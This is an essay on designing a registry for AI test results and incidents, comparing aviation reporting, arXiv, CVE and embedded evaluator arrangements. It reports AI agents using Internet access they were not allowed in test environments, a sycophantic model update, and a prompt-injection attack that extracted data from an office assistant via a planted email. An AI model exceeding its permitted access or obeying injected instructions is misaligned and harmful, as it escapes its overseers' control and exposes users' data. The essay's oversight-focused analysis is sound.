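Penalties for bad results can give developers a reason not to test. A regulator can avoid most of this problem by requiring certain tests and penalising developers for skipping or concealing them, whatever the results. Drug companies, for example, can't avoid bad news by not running trials, because they need the trials to get approval. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make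 a model misbehave. Where the law requires no tests, a developer can still escape a duty to report results by not testing.

Incidents need a different rule, because a developer can't register one in advance. The registry could require every developer to state each quarter which records it searched and what it found, even if it had no incidents to list. A developer that hadn't looked would have to admit it. One that had found an incident would have to report it, publicly miss the deadline or sign a false statement.

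## Which records are public and which are restricted

A registry that requires incident reports will receive some that it can't safely show to everyone, so it also has to decide who may read them. CoRR and NCSTRL hardly had to consider this. Anyone could read CoRR's papers, and although NCSTRL's members could restrict a document, they had joined to reach more readers. Authors who wanted to hide something didn't have to submit it.

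### Why some records can't be open

A full report may give away trade secrets. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then one of its main models, excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked helpful. A detailed account of those changes would help other developers avoid the mistake, but it would also show them how OpenAI trains its models.

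Other reports contain personal data. To find out why an agent went wrong, an investigator may need its browser history or the emails it handled, which may contain many details about its users.

A report can also describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Security testers once extracted sensitive information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by planting instructions for it in an email. Until the developer fixes such a flaw, criminals could use a precise description to repeat the attack. A report on a biology test might include a working method for making something dangerous.

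The reasons for restricting a record last for different lengths of time. A flaw stops being sensitive once users have installed the fix, and a training method may lose its commercial value after a few generations of models, but a recipe for a toxin stays dangerous. Personal data can stay sensitive for decades, though an editor can often remove it without losing the lesson.

Ezell and colleagues would leave some of this material out of reports. Developers would keep it and show it to investigators on request. This works only if developers don't lose or edit the material, so the report should include a hash of it.

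### A private exchange among four laboratories

The closest precedent from the makers of the harvesting protocol is the Technical Report Interchange, which Nelson and colleagues describe. Its partners were NASA's Langley Research Center, the Air Force Research Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratory and Los Alamos. Each already had an expensive library system that it wasn't going to scrap. Three catalogued reports in MARC, a standard library format, though Los Alamos had added its own fields. The Air Force used a different format, COSATI.

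Software at each site translated the site's catalogue records into Dublin Core, a simple common format, and stored the translations where the other three sites could harvest them. Those sites then translated the records into their own formats and loaded them into their systems. A researcher at Sandia could therefore find a Los Alamos report in Sandia's catalogue. The translation probably lost some detail. Nelson and colleagues admit that basic Dublin Core couldn't express many things that mattered in NASA's publications.

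Harvesting took place "between and only between known participants", and each site logged when it harvested and when others harvested from it. This required no change to the protocol. A closed group of developers could use the same arrangement. If a record leaked, the logs would show who had copied it.

The Interchange is much weaker evidence about whether rivals would join. Its partners were publicly funded laboratories, which would not lose customers by letting each other read their catalogues. Nelson and colleagues called it "communication between friends". They also wrote when the sites had only begun to install the software, so they had no results to report.

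Each partner copied everything the others offered, but a developer might want a regulator to see a report and not a competitor. With a private exchange, outsiders also cannot tell whether a particular report exists.

### How aviation collects sensitive reports

American aviation has a much larger system, which began after the crash of TWA Flight 514. On 1 December 1974, the crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the details on to other airlines' pilots.

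The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It decided that people would report more freely if a third party received the reports and protected their identities, so it asked NASA to do this. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explain how it works:

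1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else sends a report to NASA, online or by post. The top of the form, called the identification strip, contains the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the responsible agencies with the names attached.
3. If it describes a hazard that needs attention, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to whoever could fix the problem, such as an airport.
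4. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter as proof of filing, deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original.
6. NASA adds the reports it has studied closely to a public database.

The reporter gets limited protection in return. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was accidental, the pilot had no violation on record in the previous five years, and the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a pilot isn't competent to fly. The FAA doesn't use the reports as evidence in other cases, but it can act on what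 it learns from other sources.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days. In June 2026 it received 11,992, according to NASA ASRS's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), and issued 35 alerts, about one for every 340 reports. It has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976.

It's harder to tell how much safer this has made flying. NASA doesn't verify the reports, and it concedes in its newsletter that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Some alerts clearly had an effect. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. But NASA can't order anyone to fix anything. In a report NASA published in August 2026, a controller said that controllers had "been screaming" for years about a dangerous approach to Teterboro airport in New Jersey.

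An AI registry could copy the separation between the body that receives reports and the body that punishes. It could also copy the exclusion of accidents, so that a developer would get some protection for reporting a near miss but not for reporting a death its model caused.

### Removing names when there are few developers

Removing the name from an aviation report hides the reporter well because aviation has so many people. If 100,000 pilots could have written a report, identifying the author would take about 17 yes-or-no details, each ruling out half of the remaining pilots. With eight AI developers, three such details would be enough. For example, a reader might be able to identify the developer by knowing whether it lets people download its models, sells mainly to businesses and uses outside testers.

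An editor could remove these details too, but other developers may need them. If a record says only "An agent left its test environment", the company is well hidden but readers learn little. They would learn far more from "A testing partner's environment had an Internet connection that the developer believed was closed", though the partner's other clients could probably guess whose environment it was.

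Developers could also expose each other by denying involvement, however carefully an anonymous report was edited. If the report caused alarm, customers would ask every developer whether the incident was theirs. The seven uninvolved developers could truthfully say no and would have good reason to. The eighth could lie or stay silent, and silence would identify it. Grossman described this unravelling among sellers of apples.

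Combining reports helps conceal who sent them if there are enough reports. A registry could wait until at least three developers had reported the same kind of failure, then describe it without names. California's annual summary will leave out names, but if the state receives only one report in a year, many readers will guess who sent it.

A hospital choosing a model also needs to know which developer had the incident, so removing developers' names from the main registry would be a mistake.

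Removing names makes more sense for employees, because large developers have thousands of them. A report can name the company and still conceal the engineer who wrote it, unless only a small team knew about the event. The registry could return the identification strip from these reports and keep no copy, as NASA does.

### What AI companies share now

Competing developers already exchange some information privately through the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a hearing in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Deciding what they could share took about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

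The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), and threats include information about possible attackers. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons. Sharing is voluntary, but the Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

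Rivals will therefore share some sensitive information, especially when they face the same attackers. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so each member gains from the others' warnings. A developer's own mistake is harder to share. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, but Anthropic searched its test records in July 2026 only after OpenAI's public announcement. That was about two months after a team at OpenAI had noticed its agents using the Internet. OpenAI's leaders may not have understood enough to warn anyone earlier. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered such an event.

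In May, Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information. It also described how a developer might informally brief a government agency about a new ability or early test results. Such briefings could reach officials sooner than a formal report, but they leave no public record.

Some proposals would include more organisations. An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, collects warnings about security threats from organisations in an industry and passes them to the others. Banks have had one for decades. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI version, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings across critical industries.

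Experts seem to want something like this. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness among ways to improve AI security. Three of the authors work for Irregular, the company whose misunderstanding with Anthropic left agents with an open Internet connection. They disclose that several recommendations could bring Irregular business, but their examples are testing, auditing, standards and public investment, not information sharing.

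An ISAC could warn a power company about an attack that a developer had seen. But it would serve only its members, so a researcher or a patient could not find out what members had reported.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 comes closer to a public registry. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a shared repository that anyone can read. The repository could include risk assessments, stress-test results and testing tools.

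The promise about incidents is less specific. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that everyone had committed to sharing alerts better after serious incidents. The declaration commits policy makers, researchers and developers to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and it calls rapid alert systems essential. But it doesn't specify what they must report, to whom or by when. In the next, more detailed paragraph, the signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The text also mentions early signs of serious harm, so it could cover a near miss like the agents' escape.

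Alerts would also have to be shared faster than most registry entries. The Frontier Model Forum separates reporting from incident response, in which a company's teams and the affected parties work together in real time. A daily harvest would be fast enough for reports but too slow for incident response.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch government's copy, posted a day later, lists nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and no longer includes the company Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the areas that need immediate results. A shared repository would benefit from numbering the versions of its own founding document.

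Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks it is too weak. The text also doesn't explain who decides which findings are "non-sensitive". If each developer decides for itself, it could withhold a bad result by calling it sensitive, and readers of the repository would never learn that the test took place.

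### A public entry for every restricted report

A registry could divide each record into a short public entry, or stub, and a restricted body with a release date. This would let developers keep sensitive details from the public but prevent them from hiding that a report exists.

Suppose OpenAI had filed a report on 1 June 2026 about the Internet access that its team noticed in late May. The stub might have looked like this:

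| Field | Public stub |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 2026-0417 |
| Date filed | 1 June 2026 |
| Developer | OpenAI |
| Type | Near miss: agents used Internet access they weren't supposed to have |
| Hash | The fingerprint of the full report |
| Reason for restriction | Unfixed flaw |
| Release date | 30 August 2026, or earlier if OpenAI fixes the flaw |

The body would have explained how the agents got out. The registry could have shown it immediately to regulators and other developers, so that the developers could check their own test environments. One of Anthropic's break-ins dated from April. If OpenAI had understood enough to give a warning on 1 June, the warning might have led Anthropic to find that break-in about seven weeks sooner.

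The right readers and release date depend on why the report is sensitive:

| Reason for restriction | Who could read the body | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Unfixed flaw | Regulators, and organisations that could fix the flaw or defend against it | After the fix, or after 90 days at most |
| Trade secret | Regulators and independent investigators, but not competitors | After two years |
| Personal data | Investigators who need it | An edited version immediately |
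| Dangerous method | A small group of vetted specialists | No fixed date, but a review every year |

The 90-day limit is common in software security. The other periods are suggestions, and a registry would have to adjust them with experience. The registry should also log everyone who opens a restricted report, as the Interchange's partners logged their harvests.

Removing a single name from a report before release changes the hash of the whole file, so readers can't check the edited version against the public hash. The developer could avoid this by hashing each section separately and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree, as an append-only log does with its entries. Readers could then check the sections they received against the public hash even if other sections remained closed.

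### Stubs that reveal too much

Even a short stub can do harm. Attackers would have learned from the example above that there was a way out of OpenAI's test environment, and lawyers and journalists would have had a reason to call. For an unfixed flaw, the registry could at first publish only the identifier, date and hash, then add the developer and type when the body of the record becomes public. Readers could then use the hash to check whether the record had been changed in the meantime.

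Because of the delay, a hospital choosing a model in June would not see that one of the developers had a problem. The delay is reasonable for a near miss that attackers could exploit, but if the incident has already hurt somebody, the developer's name should appear immediately.

An entry's date alone may identify the developer, for example if the entry appears the day after a company takes its service offline. To prevent this, every developer could file one sealed entry each Monday, even if it had nothing to report. Most entries would contain only a statement to that effect, and outsiders couldn't tell which ones until the registry opened them. A developer would still send urgent reports to the regulator at once, and only the public entry would wait until Monday.

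Restricting a result can also reveal what it was, which could show a thief which model is worth stealing. Suppose 10% of biology tests have alarming results, and a developer restricts all of those and 5% of the rest. Of every 1,000 tests, it would restrict 100 alarming ones and 45 harmless ones, so a restricted entry would have a 69% chance of concealing an alarming result.

The registry can avoid this by deciding which kinds of test to restrict before anybody knows the results. If it restricted every test of a certain kind, the chance would be 10%, the same as for any test of that kind. But readers would lose the harmless results too, so the registry should do this only where knowing the result would itself be dangerous. For most tests, it could restrict the questions and methods but publish the score.

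### Restrictions that never end

A release date has little effect if the developer can keep postponing it. If a registry reviewed its restricted reports once a year and extended 90% of the restrictions each time, 59% of the reports would still be closed after five years (0.9⁵). If it extended only half each time, 3% would still be closed.

Reviewers may lean towards extensions, because people will blame them for a harmful release but seldom notice an unnecessary restriction. Reports should therefore open automatically unless the developer gives a specific reason for more time, and somebody other than the developer should decide whether that reason is good enough. The stub should show every extension and the reason for it. For trade secrets, the registry could allow only one extension. Dangerous methods may have to stay closed indefinitely, but if only one paragraph of a long report describes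 a toxin, the registry should withhold that paragraph and release the rest.

The registry also needs its own copy of each report that is due for later release. If only the developer holds the report, by the release date the company may have lost it, gone out of business or changed its mind about publishing. Keeping copies centrally gives up some of the local control that makes a federation attractive, and a central store of unfixed flaws and dangerous methods would be a tempting target for hackers.

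Encryption could reduce the risk. The developer would encrypt the report, deposit it with the registry and divide the key among three outside organisations so that any two could open the file together. The developer couldn't block the release, and no single organisation could read the report early. A thief would need the encrypted file and two parts of the key to read the report.

NASA avoids these difficulties by destroying the original reports, so there is nothing to steal or keep closed. This also means nobody can later compare the published version with the original. That matters little when a pilot is describing a mistake, but developers have more reason to reword their reports, so an AI registry needs to keep the originals.

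## Who checks the records, runs the registry and pays for it

A registry could keep a report for years and open it on the promised date without anybody having checked that it was true. CoRR deliberately made papers public quickly and left checking them to others. When a critic, A. J. van Loon, used "publication" to mean what a journal does, Halpern used the word only for "making public" and called a journal's approval "certification". Authors want both publication and certification, because they need readers for their ideas and proof of approval for promotions and grants.

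### What moderators check

Moderators checked papers for relevance mainly so that readers who had signed up for email notices of new papers in a subject area would not be sent irrelevant ones. Papers that fitted no subject area could go under "Other".

A second filter applied to authors. arXiv's software accepted papers from anyone at a university, or at a government or industrial laboratory it recognised. Halpern explains that everyone else had to ask first and give some argument that they did research. The filter dated from when the archive held only physics, and was meant to make "crackpot" papers easier to reject. CoRR received very few such requests and refused none.

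Outside groups could certify records after they are posted. Halpern described a journal that would host no papers itself. Its editors would review papers in the usual way and then link to the copies in CoRR. One physics journal already worked like this. A paper written for both economists and computer scientists could carry a certificate from each field. An AI registry could likewise let regulators, auditors and evaluators attach their findings to an entry, including findings that contradict each other.

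Even checking papers for relevance is hard work at arXiv, which now receives about 1,350 submissions a day. It has a little over 200 volunteer moderators, so each would have to look at nearly 200 papers a month. To keep its workload down, arXiv's computer science section has relied on outside review for some papers since October 2025, accepting review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has reviewed them.

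### Why readers can't check a test score

Van Loon thought unreviewed papers were acceptable only if CoRR was "not meant to be reliable, but only informative of what people are doing". Halpern replied that computer scientists read and cited unreviewed papers all the time. They chose papers by the author's reputation, colleagues' recommendations, references in other papers and a quick look at the abstract and introduction. A mathematician who doubts a proof can check it line by line using only the paper.

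Anyone who doubts a test score has to run the test again, which requires access to the model and the questions. The model may exist only inside the company, and the questions may be secret. A single run can also cost tens of thousands of dollars. The registry's readers would also differ from those Halpern described, who were specialists reading papers in or near their own field. A hospital manager choosing a model may never have run a test of any kind.

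Experts have trouble as well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of measuring whether AI systems might escape human control is at a very early stage. Companies don't make standard claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and it is hard to tell whether training has just taught a model to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks outside auditors are valuable but worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the methods were more developed than they are.

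The registry should record who checked what, rather than give records a single "certified" stamp. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a developer ran a safety test as described, and readers could take the stamp to mean that the model is safe.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registry staff read the form | The record is complete and in the right place | Whether it is true |
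| An outsider marks the saved answers again | The score follows from the answers | Whether the tester kept only the best of several runs |
| An outsider repeats the test | Somebody else gets about the same score | Whether the test measures the danger |
| An outsider works inside the company | Whether the developer left out tests or ignored their results | Anything the outsider couldn't see or can't publish |

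The registry could not afford to repeat every test, but it could have an outsider repeat a random sample. Suppose a developer files 40 results and four are false. If the outsider repeats five, the chance of picking at least one false result is about 43%. If the outsider repeats ten, it is 70%. The developer must not know in advance which results will be chosen, and has to keep the model available until the checks are over.

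### METR inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026 evaluators began to work inside the companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR now had access similar to an employee's. The company reasoned that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of that material would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators could look at it and publish their conclusions.

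According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station in the largest banks. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

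Two METR reports from 5 November show how much access to unpublished material can help a reviewer and how much redaction can hinder one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI models will speed up AI research dangerously. METR read a private version of Anthropic's report and other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had much less evidence for that judgement.

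Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is far broader than the categories it announced in October. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

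CoRR published papers without certifying them. This report is nearly the reverse, because readers learn what METR concluded but have to take most of the reasons on trust. It is still worth having, provided METR stays independent and readers know how much is missing.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with four organisations.

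| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to find faults during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
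| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms under which Apollo Research can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the pilot.

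Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets a stricter limit, which bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff will study at least one such model. The OpenAI board committee that oversees safety will get the full report, while OpenAI will see the public version before release and can ask for redactions. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. A registry should ask every evaluator for such a list, because it shows readers what the evaluator asked to examine and couldn't.

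*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit the next day, but less so for an embarrassing score. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* defines a security vulnerability as a flaw that attackers could soon exploit and that has a specific, feasible fix. Transluce warns the developer about these vulnerabilities before publishing. It puts most of the problems it finds, such as behaviour that makes a model untrustworthy, in a separate category. A registry could allow delays for security vulnerabilities and require a stated reason for any other delay.

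Several researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

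The critics are right that this falls short of Altman's promise, and Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The rule about conversations matters most for a registry. If a developer leaves tests out of the plan it registers, an employee may be the only person who could tell an outsider about them, and may well keep quiet if the company has to be told about the conversation first.

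### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord includes independent audits and protections against AI systems getting into places they shouldn't, and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

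Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards are set.

An audit of internal controls normally checks whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them. It could find that a developer has no rule for reporting an agent's escape to the company's leaders, which would have been useful to know at OpenAI in May. It wouldn't establish that a particular test score is right. A registry should therefore link an audit to the developer as a whole, separately from checks on single records.

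### Who pays the checkers

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. By Anthropic's standard, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's money, but it also sells help with adopting AI to businesses and governments, and a frightening report could hurt those sales.

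Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace, approves the staff, and decides on requests for more access. Transluce also hopes to return in 2027 for a longer assessment, and an evaluator might soften a report to be invited back, even if nobody asks it to. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks its project looks much like contract work.

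Demand for auditors will probably grow. Gekker and colleagues consulted specialists, who ranked methods for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh in importance among ways to improve AI security.

Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and the registry or a regulator could assign evaluators to companies. A developer then couldn't replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, and an evaluator's income wouldn't depend on pleasing any one developer. The fund would also have to pay for enough staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

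### How arXiv paid its way

CoRR had no budget of its own. It depended on grants that the National Science Foundation and the US Defense Department's research agency had made to arXiv and NCSTRL, and volunteers did much of the work the grants didn't cover. Halpern thought basic services were cheap to provide but new development was expensive, which is partly why CoRR's poor user interface took so long to improve.

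Van Loon worried about the archive's finances and suggested charging readers for downloads. Halpern doubted that this was the best solution. He thought an archive's best protection was to hold a lot of documents, because a community will find a way to keep something it depends on.

arXiv's history supports this. It moved from Los Alamos to Cornell University in 2001, where it came to rely on the university, fees from other libraries, foundations and gifts. Philanthropic grants are now helping to pay for its move to independence from Cornell. But NCSTRL gave access to far more computer science papers than CoRR did in 1998, and it closed anyway. Its papers mostly sat on departments' own servers, so readers could lose NCSTRL without losing the papers.

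The people who depended on arXiv belonged to universities and libraries that could pay for it. An AI registry's readers would include patients, journalists and small businesses, who have no shared budget. Developers are best able to pay, but some of them might be glad if the registry closed.

### The CVE list

The CVE list of software flaws is the closest working example of a registry with many contributors and one index. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains the list under a contract with CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. More than 400 organisations, many of them software companies, can assign CVE numbers to flaws.

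Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a company's program. If the company is one of these organisations, it takes a number from a block it has reserved and prepares a fix. It then publishes an entry that gives a description and the affected versions, and the entry appears on the central list. If no organisation covers the program, a fallback body assigns the number. A researcher who thinks a company has wrongly refused to assign a number can appeal to the organisation above it.

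Companies therefore label flaws in their own products, by different standards. The Linux developers began assigning their own numbers in 2024 and give one to almost any bug fix that might affect security. A company that had as many flaws but disclosed fewer of them would have a shorter list.

AI incidents mostly fall outside the CVE system. OpenAI has a policy on assigning CVE numbers but asks people to report AI safety issues through separate channels. If an agent escaped through a flaw in OpenAI's software, the flaw could get a CVE number but the escape would not.

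On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE board that its contract to run the list would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. Without the central list, hundreds of organisations could still have found flaws but would have had no common place to publish their CVE numbers.

Alternatives followed quickly. Members of the CVE board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to end the list's dependence on one government. A computer security centre in Luxembourg launched GCVE, a system in which each organisation issues numbers with its own prefix, without going through a central body. The European Union's cybersecurity agency opened a vulnerability database in May, although European law had required one since before the scare.

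The list survived, and its workload then grew sharply. By mid-November 2026, it had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, or more than 300 a day, compared with less than half that total in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws.

CVE numbering has kept up because hundreds of organisations share the work and a basic entry is short. Analysis is harder to scale. Staff at NIST, the US standards agency, add details such as severity ratings to CVE entries in a separate, centrally run database, and they already had a large backlog in 2024, when there were far fewer flaws. An AI registry should also share the numbering among many organisations, and save its experts for the small share of reports that need them.

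### Four possible hosts

| Host | Independence from developers | Legal power to obtain reports | Funding | If the government changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Strong, though companies lobby it | Yes, within its law | Public budget | At risk, especially without a law behind it |
| International body | Fairly strong | None of its own | Member countries | Survives, but may lose a major funder |
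| Independent nonprofit | Strong if developers don't control its money | None | Grants, fees or contracts | Safe unless a government is its main funder |
| Industry association | Weak | None, though members can sign contracts | Members' fees | Mostly unaffected |

Only a regulator can compel developers to report, and the clinical trial registers suggest that this matters a great deal. But a regulator can lose this power. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The duty to report to ClinicalTrials.gov, however, comes from an act of Congress and has survived every change of president since 2007. A regulator also covers only one country or state, and foreign developers may be reluctant to send it their secrets.

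An international body could bring countries together, as the World Health Organization does for trial registers, but it would depend on what its members let it collect. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, and described its ways of measuring risk in general terms. Such answers are useful background, but they aren't records of particular tests or incidents. Losing a member can also be expensive. The United States was the World Health Organization's largest funder until it left in January 2026.

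A nonprofit can be independent of both governments and developers, but its legal form doesn't guarantee this. The CVE list is run by a nonprofit, MITRE, and still nearly lost its funding because a single agency paid for it. A nonprofit registry with one large donor, or one large developer among its donors, would have the same weakness.

A registry run by an industry association would be the quickest to set up. The Frontier Model Forum already has staff, its members' trust and a signed agreement on sharing information. But its six members would write the rules for reports about themselves, and they could weaken or leave any arrangement that embarrassed them. The association could supply the registry with warnings, but it shouldn't decide what counts as an incident.

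The best arrangement is probably for a nonprofit to run the public index and assign the numbers, while regulators use their legal powers to obtain reports and pass on the public entries. Developers would pay a levy, fixed by law for several years at a time so that they couldn't cut it after a bad report. If the registry cost $10 million a year and eight developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $1.25 million. The $10 million would be about 5% of what Anthropic alone expects to invest each year in evaluation. The registry should also hold at least a year's costs in reserve, which would have made MITRE's one-day warning manageable.

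This would need a law, and the companies or a future government could try to get it repealed. Until one passes, philanthropic grants could pay for a smaller, voluntary registry, though voluntary reporting would leave gaps.

### Several hosts instead of one

Several organisations could each hold a full copy of the registry and be ready to run it. If each host has a 5% chance of closing in any year, a single host has a 40% chance of closing within ten years. Three hosts that fail independently have about a 6% chance of all closing in that time. Their failures are independent only if they have different funders and answer to different governments. Three American nonprofits with grants from the same agency could all lose their funding at once.

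Extra hosts also make it harder to suppress a report. A court or a minister in one country could order the local host to remove an entry, but the others would still have it. This is a drawback when there is a good reason to remove a report, such as a patient's name in it, because somebody then has to persuade every host to delete it.

The running costs would rise too, but they wouldn't triple if the extra hosts mainly stored copies. Disagreements between hosts may be a bigger problem than the cost of storage. If one host merges two incidents and another keeps them apart, their totals will differ, and readers won't know which to quote. The hosts would need one body at a time to make these decisions, and a rule for who takes over. Each host could issue numbers with its own prefix, as GCVE's members do, but one event might then get three numbers, and somebody would have to match them up.

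Restricted reports need more caution because each extra copy increases the risk of theft. All the hosts could hold the public entries and hashes, and only two of them the encrypted reports.

To keep a registry going, another host would need more than a copy of the records. It would also need the right to use the same name and web addresses, a list of contacts at each developer, and staff who have practised accepting new reports. The CVE Foundation could copy the public CVE list, for example, but MITRE owns the CVE trademark. The hosts of an AI registry should agree on who may use its name and numbers before it opens, while they are still on good terms.
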